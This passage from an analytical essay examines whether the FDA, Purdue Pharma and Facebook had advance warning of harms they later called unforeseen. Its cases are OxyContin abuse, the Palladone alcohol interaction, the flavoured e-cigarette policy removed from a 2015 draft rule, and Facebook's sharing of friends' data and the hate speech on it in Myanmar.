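The FDA-approved label told patients to swallow the tablets whole, because breaking, chewing or crushing them could rapidly release "a potentially toxic dose of oxycodone". It also called OxyContin "a potential drug of abuse" and told patients to protect it from theft. The label therefore showed both how to release the drug quickly and that people might want to abuse it, but did not connect the two. The warning about crushing is grade 2 as a warning of accidental poisoning. It barely counts as a warning of deliberate abuse, because the makers of controlled-release drugs customarily print something similar. GAO thought it might even have shown abusers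 how to abuse the drug.

The same label included the claim that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue had no clinical studies to support it. Purdue (2017) maintained that the FDA had added the sentence on its own initiative, citing testimony from a Dr. Reder and the recollection of Curtis Wright, one of the FDA officials who approved the label. Purdue had an obvious interest in this account, but it is consistent with the testimony of Jenkins, who described the belief as the FDA's own. The FDA's reasons were that an intact tablet gives no rush and that Purdue had sold MS Contin for years without significant reports of abuse.

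The FDA's medical reviewers had been more careful. The *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2007), which Purdue and federal prosecutors signed when the company pleaded guilty, quotes from reviews the FDA completed in October 1995. One reviewer found OxyContin about as good as ordinary oxycodone, with similar side effects, and wrote, "I would not allow a 'better' claim." In a companion review, the FDA advised that "care should be taken to limit competitive promotion". These are good warnings about exaggerated advertising, and some Purdue staff received them, but none of the quoted passages is about crushing the tablets.

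Accounts of what the FDA understood do not fully agree. GAO, which interviewed FDA officials, reported that the agency "did not recognize" in 1995 that dissolving and injecting the drug could defeat the controlled release and give an immediate high. Yet less than two years before GAO's report, Jenkins had told the Senate that the FDA knew an injected tablet could be lethal. Perhaps the officials had considered the overdose but not the high, although both happen because the drug is no longer released slowly.

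Medical journals had also covered the abuse of controlled-release opioids. In 1990, the journal *Cancer* published a paper by J. C. Crews and D. D. Denson on recovering morphine from a controlled-release preparation. The same year, a newsletter on drug reactions ran a notice titled *IV abuse of morphine extracted from slow-release tablets*. The title alone is a grade 2 warning for drugs of this type, since it names both the abuse and the method. Nobody has shown that the FDA's reviewers saw either item. But the agency assesses a new drug's potential for abuse partly by its similarity to others in its class, and it was relying on the good record of a slow-release morphine tablet, so searching for reports of trouble with such tablets was an obvious step.

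*Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* (DiMario, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes an older case that bears on whether the practice could spread. In the mid-1970s drug users found that they could crush Talwin, a brand of the opioid pentazocine, with an antihistamine and inject the mixture for a heroin-like high. In 1982 the manufacturer brought out a version containing naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, so that injecting it no longer gave the high. Abuse then fell steeply, although cheaper heroin may have been part of the reason. Talwin was not a controlled-release drug, so the case could not have shown that abusers would seek out a twelve-hour tablet, but it did show that crushing and injecting a legal painkiller could become common enough to worry Congress.

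None of these records contains a forecast that people would crush OxyContin on a large scale, so the FDA's sentence is probably true as worded, but it does little to excuse the label. The FDA had enough evidence to ask how easily a user could get the drug out of the tablet, and without an answer it had little reason to tell doctors that the design was believed to reduce abuse.

Jenkins and his colleagues did change their approach. In 2003 GAO recommended that companies applying to sell drugs like OxyContin submit a plan for detecting abuse. The FDA agreed, and by 2005 it expected these plans from makers of strong opioids. Nobody had used them in 1995, and the government's own monitoring was weak. The main federal survey of emergency departments covered 21 metropolitan areas, lagged by about a year and could not produce estimates for rural areas, where OxyContin abuse first appeared.

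### Palladone

In the same 2005 testimony, the FDA described a second drug whose danger it had missed. Palladone, also from Purdue, was a controlled-release capsule of hydromorphone, a strong opioid. Before approving it, the FDA had laboratory evidence that alcohol could extract the drug from the capsule. The agency treated this as a sign of how the drug could be abused, and said later that neither it nor Purdue had anticipated a life-threatening interaction in patients.

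Soon after the approval, the company gave 24 healthy men the lowest dose of the capsule, 12 milligrams, with eight ounces of an alcoholic drink. When the drink was 40 per cent alcohol, the strength of spirits, the average concentration of hydromorphone in the blood was 5.5 times as high as with the capsule alone. At 20 per cent, the strength of a mixed drink, it was 1.9 times as high, and at beer strength it hardly changed, although some of the men had much higher exposures than the average. Eight ounces of spirits is more than five standard American measures, so the worst result required heavy drinking.

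On 13 July 2005 the FDA announced that the company would suspend sales of Palladone. The agency knew of no patient who had suffered life-threatening effects. The outcome was much better than with OxyContin, but the claim that the danger was a surprise is weaker, because the laboratory result showed the whole mechanism and the test that revealed the danger was small enough for the company to have run before approval. The FDA had thought about abusers of Palladone but overlooked patients, the reverse of its mistake with OxyContin.

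### What Purdue has admitted

Purdue's staff knew more than the FDA did. The *Agreed Statement of Facts* is the safest evidence of this, because the company accepted it in a criminal case. In February and March 1995, months before approval, Purdue had market researchers hold focus groups with forty family doctors, rheumatologists and surgeons. Some were worried about addiction, and one comment was that the drug's "biggest negative" was the potential for abuse. This is a grade 1 warning, and Purdue certainly received it, because it had paid for the research.

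Purdue also ran its own extraction test, which found that crushing a 10-milligram tablet, stirring it in water and drawing the liquid through cotton into a syringe could recover about 68 per cent of the oxycodone. Meanwhile the company was training sales representatives to say that the drug was harder to extract from OxyContin than from other painkillers. The statement gives no date for the test, but *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* (Severino, Shadfar and colleagues, 2018) says the result was already known when OxyContin went on sale in 1996. If that is right, Purdue had a grade 2 warning from its own laboratory when sales began.

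From December 1995 to June 2001, certain Purdue supervisors and employees promoted OxyContin "with the intent to defraud or mislead" as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers. Some sales representatives told doctors that it caused no "buzz" and that they could use it to "weed out" addicts. These claims were based partly on the FDA's sentence about delayed absorption. An internal Purdue report from 1995, quoted by Meier, had called that sentence "so valuable" that it could be the drug's principal selling tool.

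Purdue's admissions about patients are more detailed. In February 1999 a British affiliate sent the company an analysis of two trials, listing 19 patients with possible symptoms of opioid withdrawal. The analysis concluded that, "as expected," some patients had become physically dependent. It added that many of the symptoms could have been returning pain, and that dependence should not be a clinical problem if patients did not stop the drug suddenly. Physical dependence also differs from addiction.

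A journal article that Purdue staff helped to draft, published in March 2000, told doctors that patients on less than 60 milligrams a day could stop taking the drug without tapering the dose. Purdue sent it to the whole sales force that June. In February 2001 a reviewer went back to the data from one of the trials and listed eleven patients with possible withdrawal symptoms. An employee asked whether the finding was worth writing up or would only "add to the current negative press", and a supervisor advised against writing it up at that point. Sales representatives received more than 10,000 further copies of the article over the next few months.

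The company admitted much less, however, about crushing and snorting. In the statement, it acknowledged only that by March 2000 staff in different parts of Purdue had received reports of OxyContin abuse in various communities, which is close to the date Goldenheim gave. Anyone trying to show that he was wrong about the earlier years has to rely on evidence that prosecutors gathered but never presented at a trial.

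### What the prosecutors alleged

Federal prosecutors in western Virginia investigated Purdue for four years and set out their case in a confidential 120-page report in 2006. Meier obtained a copy and described it in 2018. According to the prosecutors, the company received the following items before 2000.

| Date | What arrived | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | An older journal article on drug users who extracted morphine from MS Contin to inject it | Richard Sackler, of the owning family, and Howard Udell, Purdue's chief lawyer |
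| 1996 | A company scientist's email about drug users who discussed MS Contin online, mostly "as a morphine source" | Several members of the Sackler family |
| 1997 | An article in *American Family Physician* on how easy it was to extract morphine from MS Contin | Goldenheim |
| March 1998 | Udell's memo "MS Contin Abuse", with Vancouver newspaper reports of abuse and street prices | Seven members of the Sackler family |
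| 1999 | An account of internet chat rooms where people described snorting OxyContin | Richard Sackler, by then president of Purdue |
| 1999 | A message from a drug investigator near Cincinnati, who kept seeing OxyContin abuse increase | Udell |

The early items are about MS Contin, so they are warnings about OxyContin only by analogy, but Purdue drew the same analogy itself. Goldenheim told the Senate in 2002 that MS Contin's good record had given the company no reason to expect trouble with OxyContin. According to prosecutors, someone had sent him an article five years earlier on how to extract the morphine from MS Contin. He could answer that an article on extraction is no evidence that abusers particularly wanted the tablet.

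In a 1998 study, researchers from the University of British Columbia asked drug dealers and users in Vancouver what legal drugs sold for on the street. MS Contin fetched the highest price of any prescription opioid. A 30-milligram tablet that cost a dollar in a pharmacy sold for up to $40. In an editorial in the same journal, Brian Goldman, a doctor who was then a paid speaker for Purdue, wrote that drug abusers "coveted" long-acting opioids, contrary to what people had supposed, and that this "should ring alarm bells". Together, the study and the editorial are the best advance warning in the opioid case. They give the kind of harm, the reason for it and a street price, and they appeared when doctors were writing about 1.9 million OxyContin prescriptions a year.

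Purdue did not send the study to the FDA or tell its representatives about it. One sales official told a grand jury that the company had instead given him an older survey to show doctors, in which the researchers had concluded that time-release opioids did not attract drug abusers. Robert Josephson, a Purdue spokesman, told Meier that the company had no duty to report the study and had not thought its results significant, because the study was small and people already knew that morphine could be abused. Both points have some merit, but the study's researchers had found that slow-release morphine was the most expensive prescription opioid on the street, which is the sort of unusual signal that Goldenheim said had never appeared.

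The prosecutors also counted 117 notes from 1997 to 1999 in which representatives used the words "street value", "crush" or "snort" when describing visits to doctors and other medical professionals. The number is hard to interpret because Meier gives no total, and a national sales force must have written a great many notes in three years. Some of the 117 may also record a representative assuring a doctor that the drug was hard to crush and inject, since that was part of the sales pitch.

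In 1999, after police had arrested a local doctor, Jim Speed, a Purdue representative in Florida, wrote, "I feel like we have a credibility problem with our product." J. David Haddox, a Purdue executive, suggested a crisis-response plan. Michael Friedman, later chief executive, thought it unnecessary and wrote that the story was not "a repetitive pattern or something new". He may have believed this, but the prosecutors reported that doctors elsewhere had been arrested on similar charges by the end of that year.

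In June 2000 Mark Alfonso, the vice-president of marketing, told Friedman in an email that when he managed MS Contin sales in the Midwest he had heard of abuse "all the time and from everywhere", and that some pharmacies had refused to stock the drug for fear of robbery. Friedman forwarded the email to Udell and asked, "You want all this chat on email?" The email is one of the most damaging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Alfonso was recalling this after OxyContin had become a scandal, and hindsight may have affected his memory.

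### The executives' defence and the 2007 pleas

Friedman, Udell and Goldenheim always said they learned of significant OxyContin abuse in early 2000, when the federal prosecutor in Maine issued an alert, and then acted quickly. In September 2006 their lawyers spent two days arguing this to the Virginia prosecutors and presented evidence for it. Goldenheim's lawyer, Andrew Good, later said nobody had charged the men with false testimony or concealment "because none of that happened".

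Records from outside the company partly support them. At a U.S. House hearing in August 2001, Terrance Woodworth of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) said his agency had opened one OxyContin case in 1996, about three in 1998 and half a dozen in 1999. There were 37 in 2000, and the total had reached 168 by the hearing. Diane Gibbons, the district attorney of a Pennsylvania county where the drug had since caused deaths, said she had not heard of it until 2000. A reasonable person could have missed the problem in 1998. Woodworth nonetheless had no doubt that Purdue had known earlier, because it had some of the best pharmaceutical expertise in the world, but he gave no document to support this inference.

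The Virginia prosecutors wanted to charge the three men with felonies. *Just Unsealed* (Posner, 2020) published a separate six-page Justice Department memo of 6 October 2006 that recommended charges including conspiracy, money laundering and fraud. Senior officials in Washington refused to approve the felony charges. John Brownlee, the chief prosecutor in western Virginia, later testified that the lesser charges were appropriate. But a former DEA official told Meier that Brownlee had privately said he was "outgunned" by Purdue's lawyers.

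In May 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to a felony, misbranding a drug with intent to defraud or mislead. Three executives pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The company paid $600 million, and the executives paid $34.5 million between them and had to do community service. The plea papers include a non-prosecution agreement between the U.S. Attorney's Office and the company.

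The misdemeanour is very weak evidence of what the men knew, because under American drug law an executive who had the authority to prevent or correct a misbranding is guilty even if he was unaware of it. This rule is stricter than the ordinary legal test of foreseeability. All three refused to agree that they had personally known everything in the statement of facts. Good (2007), in *Defense Memorandum Concerning Sentencing of Dr. Paul Goldenheim*, told the court that the statement contained "not the slightest evidence" of his client's personal fault. He added that nothing in the record showed that the misbranding had harmed any patient or caused any of the abuse.

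Good was right about the statement, but both sides had negotiated it, and the court did not have the prosecutors' longer report. If the prosecutors described the documents accurately, Purdue's president and its chief lawyer both received reports of OxyContin abuse in 1999, and Goldenheim's claim that the company heard of no particular problem for four years is false. It has not been proven that Goldenheim himself knew this when he testified.

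### Purdue since the pleas

In his 2002 statement, Goldenheim promised the Senate a safer product. He said there was no proven technology for making strong painkillers resistant to abuse, and that Purdue was testing a combination of oxycodone and naloxone. The maker of Talwin had added naloxone to its tablets twenty years earlier. The comparison is not entirely fair, because naloxone does little to prevent abuse by people who swallow too many tablets, and Jenkins pointed out that it would expose genuine patients to a drug they did not need.

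DiMario and colleagues read about 80 internal Purdue documents from 1996 to 2006, along with later papers and court records, to find out why Purdue took so long to make OxyContin tamper-resistant. They concluded that Purdue first proposed the change to protect its patents when a rival, Endo, applied to sell a generic version. After Purdue won its lawsuit against Endo in 2006, it slowed the work down until 2009. It replaced the original tablet in 2010, when it expected new FDA rules that would favour the change. Their evidence is about motive and is selective by design, since they searched for documents on one subject, but the dates cast doubt on Purdue's claim that preventing abuse was a corporate priority.

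Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits, and pleaded guilty to further federal felonies in 2020. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a settlement that would have protected the Sacklers from civil suits, including suits by people who had not agreed to it. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a replacement worth about $7.4 billion, most of it from the family over fifteen years. The plan was due to take effect in 2026, with a new company taking over Purdue's business.

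Lawsuits against Purdue and other opioid companies have also made internal documents public. By February 2026, a public archive run by two universities held more than 6.6 million of the industry's documents, so researchers can now check many of the companies' claims of surprise without relying on a leaked report.

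## E-cigarettes and the evidence removed from a draft rule

The FDA also claimed surprise over e-cigarettes, but the earlier evidence was in a draft rule that the agency itself had written. E-cigarettes, which reached the American market in 2007, are battery-powered devices that turn a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a mist that the user inhales. Because nothing burns, they probably do much less harm than cigarettes, so a smoker who switches completely may benefit. For a teenager who has never smoked, becoming addicted to nicotine is only a harm.

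### What Gottlieb said in 2018

Scott Gottlieb became FDA commissioner in the spring of 2017. That summer he let makers of e-cigarettes already on sale wait until August 2022 to apply for the agency's authorisation. He wanted adult smokers to have an alternative while the FDA worked on reducing the nicotine in cigarettes.

Gottlieb changed course on 12 September 2018. In his *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D., on new steps*, he wrote that the agency "didn't foresee the extent of what's now become one of our biggest challenges" and had not predicted the surge in teenage vaping, which he now called an epidemic. He said that the epidemic was already emerging when he announced the 2017 plan, but that it took hindsight and newer data to see it.

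The data came from the National Youth Tobacco Survey, a questionnaire that students fill in at school each year. Cullen, Ambrose and colleagues published the final figures that November in *Notes from the Field*. The share of high school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days rose from 11.7 per cent in 2017 to 20.8 per cent in 2018, an increase of 78 per cent. In middle schools it rose from 3.3 to 4.9 per cent. Among the high school users, 27.7 per cent vaped on at least 20 of the past 30 days in 2018, up from 20 per cent the year before.

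The rise reversed a decline, which helps Gottlieb's case, since anyone looking at the survey in the summer of 2017 could have thought that the worst was over. But the 2018 total of about 3.6 million students was not far above a level the government had already recorded. In 2015, about 3 million students, including 16 per cent of high school students, had used e-cigarettes, according to a campaign group's statement reprinted by the tobacco researcher Stanton Glantz (Glantz 2016, in *White House ignores science linking flavors and kid use of ecigs*).

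Gottlieb later repeated the claim. BloombergQuint's *Trump's FDA Delayed Regulating Vaping Until the Crackdown* quotes him as saying that the agency would have made different decisions "had we known what we know now". Like the FDA's 2002 statement on OxyContin, this claim is mainly about scale.

### The deeming rule and its docket

A 2009 law gave the FDA immediate power over cigarettes and smokeless tobacco, and let it extend that power to other tobacco products by "deeming" them subject to the law. The agency proposed to do this for e-cigarettes, cigars and waterpipe tobacco in *Deeming Tobacco Products* (2014). Any product that was not on the market on 15 February 2007, including nearly every e-cigarette, would then need authorisation. The FDA planned to wait 24 months before enforcing this requirement, and then to let products stay on sale while it reviewed their applications.

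Many comments in the docket criticised this grace period. Twenty-four health and medical organisations wrote jointly that it would let companies keep marketing products in ways that appealed to young people. Two large youth health organisations asked the FDA to allow no grace period for flavours other than tobacco. Senior members of the minority party in the House of Representatives said the plan "puts the nation's youth at risk".

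Some commenters went further and forecast that if products stayed on sale for two years without review, large numbers of adolescents would experiment with them and become established users. This is a grade 2 warning because it gives both the harm and how it would come about, but "large numbers" is too vague to count as a scale. The FDA certainly received the warning, since it summarised the argument in the rule and replied to it.

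Commenters on the other side cited a survey of e-cigarette users, many of whom switched flavours during the day and called variety "very important" in cutting down or giving up smoking. Almost half said having fewer flavours would make them crave cigarettes more. In another survey, from an online e-cigarette forum, 79 per cent said they would look to the black market if the products they used disappeared, and 14 per cent said they would go back to smoking. People who answer surveys like these tend to be enthusiasts, and they may not act as they expect to.

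### The draft of October 2015

The FDA sent its draft of the final rule to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on 19 October 2015. The marked-up copy of the FDA's *Deeming Tobacco Products* contains both this draft and the later changes.

In the draft, the FDA withheld the grace period from any product with a "characterizing flavor" other than tobacco. The rule would take effect 90 days after publication, and shops would have another 90 days to sell their stock. Flavoured e-cigarettes without authorisation would have had to come off the market in November 2016. The FDA included menthol because menthol appealed to young people much as fruit or sweet flavours did.

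The FDA insisted that this was not a ban, because a company could still apply for authorisation and bring a flavour back. According to a later comment from the University of California, San Francisco, a company could have done so by showing that the flavour helped adults quit without attracting young people. The FDA accepted that many products would disappear, at least in the short term.

The draft rule defended the policy over 17 pages. E-cigarette use among high school students had risen from 1.5 per cent in 2011 to 13.4 per cent in 2014. In a separate national study of 12- to 17-year-olds, 81 per cent of those who had ever tried e-cigarettes had started with a flavoured one, and 81.5 per cent of current users gave "comes in flavors I like" as a reason for using them. The tobacco company Lorillard had acknowledged on its website that "an abundance of fun flavors" might make children vulnerable.

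The FDA also cited a study in which ninth-graders who had tried e-cigarettes were about 2.7 times as likely as their classmates to take up smoked tobacco within a year. It responded that the evidence of adult smokers switching was "thus far largely anecdotal", and that the survey of users did not show whether they would have smoked more without the flavours.

### What happened in review

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, reviews important draft rules, and outsiders can ask to meet its staff during a review. A former OIRA official, quoted in the Center for Progressive Reform's *VapeMentors, the Fat Cat Vapor Shop, and Cosmic Fog Vapors*, told the vaping industry that taking part at this stage was "as important, if not more important" than submitting comments.

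The Los Angeles Times (2019) reviewed the meeting records and counted at least 44 meetings with industry representatives and about seven with public health experts over roughly seven weeks. One industry representative, Andrew Perraut, had worked on the proposed rule as an OMB analyst and later became a public policy director at Juul, the leading e-cigarette company.

The final rule, *Deeming Tobacco Products*, came out on 10 May 2016 without the flavour policy or the 17 pages supporting it. It gave flavoured e-cigarettes the same terms as the other products it covered. Companies had two years to apply and could keep selling their products for up to another year while the FDA reviewed the application.

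A few new paragraphs gave the reasons. The FDA still acknowledged that flavours had "an important role" in getting people to start using tobacco products. But it also cited the burden on small firms, the flavoured cigars that would stay on sale anyway because they were old enough to be exempt, and smokers' reports that flavours had helped them switch, a kind of evidence it had called largely anecdotal in the draft. It said it expected "further data on the role of flavored products in youth initiation", although it had just removed 17 pages of such data, so people who read only the published rule would have thought the FDA knew much less than it did.

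The public can see what changed because of an executive order that President Clinton signed in 1993. As quoted in POGO's *OMB Violates President's Executive Order on Transparency in Rulemaking*, the order requires an agency that has issued a rule to identify "in a complete, clear, and simple manner" the substantive changes since it submitted the draft, and to say which ones OIRA suggested. An agency can do this by posting a marked-up copy. The government released the one for the deeming rule on 27 May 2016, too late for anyone to comment on the deletions. A marked-up copy also does not show who asked for a change or why.

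Officials eventually explained the decision to the Los Angeles Times, saying that a cost-benefit analysis had suggested the burden on vape shops outweighed the possible health benefits. "In this case, the science wasn't clear," said Cecilia Muñoz, who had run the White House's Domestic Policy Council. She said they had asked whether it was reasonable to effectively shut down all these businesses while the benefits and harms were still inconclusive. Their explanation describes something closer to what de Zwart calls a permitted outcome, a risk that officials knew about and accepted, than to a surprise.

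The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* describes a 2003 audit of 85 rules, which found that OIRA's review had significantly affected more than a third. The most common effect was on the explanatory language in the preamble, where an agency sets out its evidence. In the review before FDA proposed the deeming rule in 2014, OMB had already deleted or altered the agency's concerns about the safety and manufacturing quality of e-cigarettes, according to a report posted by UCSF (2014).

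### Whether the deleted pages forecast the surge

In the removed pages, the FDA described a surge in teenage vaping that had already happened and gave part of the reason for it. It did not estimate how many teenagers would be vaping in 2018. Cullen and colleagues think the 2018 jump was probably caused by the popularity of e-cigarettes shaped like a USB stick, such as Juul, which were easy to hide, high in nicotine and available in appealing flavours. The FDA had not discussed this type of device, and of those features it had identified only the flavours.

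The pages are therefore a grade 2 warning. They identify teenagers as the victims, but this does not raise the grade because teenagers are part of the definition of this harm. The FDA's one real worry about the future was that young vapers would move on to smoking, which has not happened on a large scale. Only 1.4 per cent of students smoked cigarettes in 2025.

The FDA's own staff wrote the warning, so the agency can hardly say it was not told. Gottlieb took office a year after the marked-up copy came out, and nobody has shown that he read it. He did not mention it in his statement. His claim is fair if it means that the FDA did not expect use to nearly double in a single year. But it is misleading about what the FDA knew, since the agency had documented a similar rise, blamed flavours for part of it and tried to take them off the market.

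Gottlieb also said in the statement that the epidemic might have happened even without his 2017 delay, because under the original deadline most companies would not have applied until August 2018, and their products would have stayed on sale for at least another year. His reasoning is correct for the rule as published. Under the 2015 draft, the flavoured products would have been off the market by the end of 2016, so the deletion probably mattered more than his delay.

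It is uncertain how much difference the draft would have made. In 2018, 67.8 per cent of high school users reported using flavoured e-cigarettes, and 51.2 per cent used menthol or mint, which a policy covering only fruit and sweets would have missed. But under the draft, companies could have kept selling tobacco-flavoured versions, and some shops would have sold other flavours illegally.

### Flavours and adult smokers

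Some people welcomed the deletion. The R Street Institute's *Why deleting the FDA's ban of e-cigarette flavors is good* argued that vapers rely on flavours to keep off cigarettes, and put the risk of fatal illness from e-cigarettes at under 5 per cent of that from smoking. Smoking kills nearly half a million Americans a year, so the harm from even a modest number of adults going back to it could outweigh a good deal of harm to teenagers. Gottlieb took this argument seriously, writing in 2018 that closing the "on-ramp" for children would mean narrowing the "off-ramp" for adults.

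Ten years on, the evidence that flavours in particular help adults is still weak. In May 2026 the FDA authorised e-cigarettes in flavours other than tobacco and menthol for the first time. The products are made by Glas, and the FDA's review summary lists mango and blueberry among the flavours. The device works only after the user proves through a smartphone app that he or she is at least 21. The following month, ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) reported on an FDA memo that had found the fruit flavours not significantly better than tobacco flavour for adult smokers. This result does not prove that flavours make no difference, but it is far from what vapers and companies claimed in the docket.

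In August 2026 an appeals court overturned the FDA's refusal to authorise more than 1.2 million flavoured products, holding that the agency had unlawfully imposed a standard amounting to a "de facto ban" (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). The ruling concerns the FDA's legal powers and does not settle whether flavours help smokers. Muñoz's remark that the science wasn't clear was reasonable about adults in 2016 and still is, but it was much less reasonable about teenagers, for whom the FDA had national survey data.

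### Teenage use since

Teenage vaping has fallen substantially since 2019. Jamal, Park-Lee and colleagues report in *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students* that the rate among high school students fell from 10 per cent in 2023 to 7.8 per cent in 2024. The latest figures, from the FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey*, show that 5.2 per cent of middle and high school students used e-cigarettes in 2025. This was about 1.45 million people, well under half the 2018 number.

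In 2024, 87.6 per cent of the students who vaped still used a flavoured product. Flavours evidently attract teenagers, but the number who vape also depends on other factors, perhaps including enforcement, publicity about the risks and which device is in fashion. A survey of use cannot separate these influences. The FDA is now collecting the 2026 data.

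## Social media and the warnings in company research and regulators' audits

Facebook could keep far more of its evidence private than the FDA could. The company, founded in 2004 and renamed Meta in 2021, also owns Instagram, and by 2018 more than 2 billion people were using Facebook. Regulators in several countries examined its practices and published their findings, but much of what its staff knew became public only through leaks and lawsuits.

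### What the company said

In January 2018 Samidh Chakrabarti, a Facebook product manager who worked on elections and politics, wrote in a company post that people were using social media in unforeseen ways, with "societal repercussions that were never anticipated". He did not say who had failed to anticipate them.

Zuckerberg was more careful in his testimony to two Senate committees on 10 April 2018. In *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (2018), he said of fake news, foreign interference in elections, hate speech and the misuse of personal data, "We didn't take a broad enough view of our responsibility". He called Facebook an idealistic and optimistic company that for most of its existence had focused on the good that connecting people can do. This resembles Merton's fourth cause, in which people are so committed to a value that they don't ask what else will follow. He also said there was no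 question that Facebook should have spotted Russian interference in the 2016 election earlier.

He did not say anywhere in the written testimony that a harm was unforeseeable. The company later admitted that it had responded too slowly in Myanmar. On teenagers, it has argued that nobody has proved social media causes mental illness. A company that denies causing a harm need not say whether it saw the harm coming, so the documents here have to be read with a different question in mind.

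### Friends' data and Cambridge Analytica

The harm was that an outside app collected information about people who had never installed it, and its maker passed the information on for purposes those people knew nothing about.

By 2010, anyone who installed an app on Facebook could give its developer information about their friends as well, such as birthdays, photos, work history and the pages they had "liked". A friend could prevent this only by finding a setting on a separate page, and very few did.

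Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher, used this arrangement to collect data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that wanted to aim advertisements at voters according to their personalities. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2019), a survey firm paid about 270,000 Facebook users to install his app and take a personality test. Kogan worked out which likes went with which answers and used this to estimate the personalities of tens of millions of the users' friends. He gave Cambridge Analytica data on about 30 million Americans. PBS (2018) reported that Zuckerberg apologised in Congress over the data of 87 million users in total.

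Regulators had objected for years to the access Facebook gave outside developers. In July 2009 Canada's privacy commissioner found that the company had too few safeguards on these developers, and recommended that it stop giving them information about people who had not installed their apps. Facebook agreed to make apps ask permission for each kind of data, but whoever installed an app could still give permission on behalf of friends. That December the Electronic Privacy Information Center and a coalition of American consumer groups complained about Facebook's privacy practices to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Rosenfeld, 2011).

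The FTC settled the resulting case in November 2011. One charge was that information users limited to "Friends Only" was still shared with the apps their friends used. Facebook admitted no violation, but agreed to set up a privacy programme and have independent auditors check it every two years for 20 years. The final order of 2012, which Facebook's general counsel signed, legally required the company to look for this kind of harm in advance by identifying "reasonably foreseeable, material risks" that could lead to the unauthorised collection, use or disclosure of data.

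Ireland's regulator was much gentler. It had jurisdiction because users outside the United States and Canada had their contracts with Facebook's Irish subsidiary. It audited the subsidiary from October to December 2011, partly because of complaints from the campaign group Europe versus Facebook. The abstract of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Facebook Ireland Ltd* (2011) credits the company with a "positive approach and commitment" to privacy. But the auditors wanted Facebook to make it easier for people to decide what their friends' apps could see about them, because the simplest way to stop the sharing was to give up apps altogether. In a September 2012 follow-up, they praised the company's "constructive approach" to their recommendations, although some changes were still outstanding, according to IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals.

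The Canadian finding and the FTC's charge are grade 2 warnings, since they identify both the harm and the route to it. The Irish auditors described the same route but treated it as a problem that better settings could fix. Facebook certainly received all three. None of the regulators predicted that somebody would use the data to score voters' personalities, but scientists had published the method. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and two colleagues used data from 58,000 volunteers to show that likes could reveal traits such as political views, and warned that companies or governments could use likes this way without people noticing.

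Facebook's own managers had similar worries by then, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019). By August 2013 they had decided to end developers' access to friends' data. In September staff checked a set of apps and found one that had made more than 450 million data requests in 30 days, about 33 times its number of monthly users. An employee commented that "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason". A month later senior managers noted that developers were widely misusing their access to friends' data.

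Kogan created his app in November 2013, three months after Facebook decided to end the kind of access the app used. Facebook announced the change in April 2014 but let existing apps keep their access for another year. Kogan signed his agreement with Cambridge Analytica that June and collected most of the data during the extra year. As with flavoured e-cigarettes, the grace period allowed a practice to continue after the people in charge had decided to end it. Developers did need time to rebuild their products, though, and an immediate cut-off would probably have broken many harmless apps.

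Zuckerberg told the Senate about the 2014 announcement but did not mention the extra year in his written testimony. He also said that a developer could no longer do what Kogan had done. The Justice Department alleged that Facebook privately let more than two dozen developers keep their access after April 2015, a few of them until June 2018. It also alleged that Facebook considered how much money a developer brought in when deciding whether to enforce its rules, and never told the independent assessor checking its privacy programme. The assessor's reports would therefore not have revealed this practice to regulators.

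Facebook had also warned its investors, listing the misuse of data by developers as a risk to its business every year since it went public in 2012. On its own this is only a grade 1 warning, since lawyers tend to pad such lists. The SEC complained that Facebook did not update the wording after it learned of actual misuse. On 11 December 2015 *The Guardian* reported what Kogan had done, and within days he and Cambridge Analytica confirmed to Facebook that he had passed on personality scores. More than 30 Facebook employees, including senior managers, learned of it, but the company's filings described misuse only as a possibility until March 2018.

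Even earlier, in September 2015, employees who worked on political advertising called Cambridge Analytica a "sketchy (to say the least)" company and asked for an investigation into whether it was "scraping" Facebook, or copying data from it automatically. Kogan used a different method, so Zuckerberg's statement that Facebook learned about Kogan from journalists may well be true.

According to the law firm Haynes Boone, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's case and $100 million to settle the SEC's, without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations. Because Facebook settled, no court has tested the government's account of the internal documents. The public record from 2009 to 2012 alone shows that Facebook knew about the danger in general. The internal documents show that it had also concluded the danger was real and worth removing.

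### Incitement in Myanmar

In Myanmar, people used Facebook to stir up hatred and violence against Muslims, above all the Rohingya, a minority in the west of the country. In 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson, according to the United Nations, and some 700,000 Rohingya fled. The government denied the accusations.

Facebook had quickly become popular in Myanmar. In 2012 only 1.1 per cent of the population used the internet. The government then opened the telephone market to competition, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and mobile operators let customers use Facebook without paying for the data. Many people used no other site.

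Most of what outsiders know about the warnings to Facebook over Myanmar comes from Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian filmmaker studying at Stanford University, went to Facebook's headquarters and told Elliot Schrage, its vice-president of communications and public policy, about hate speech and false reports in Myanmar. Riots there had killed at least 80 people in 2012, and one Buddhist nationalist group had a Facebook page whose name referred to beheading Muslims. Schrage put her in touch with staff working to expand internet access and an official who dealt with civil-society groups. Callan said none of them could deal with the problem. She went back to the headquarters in March 2014.

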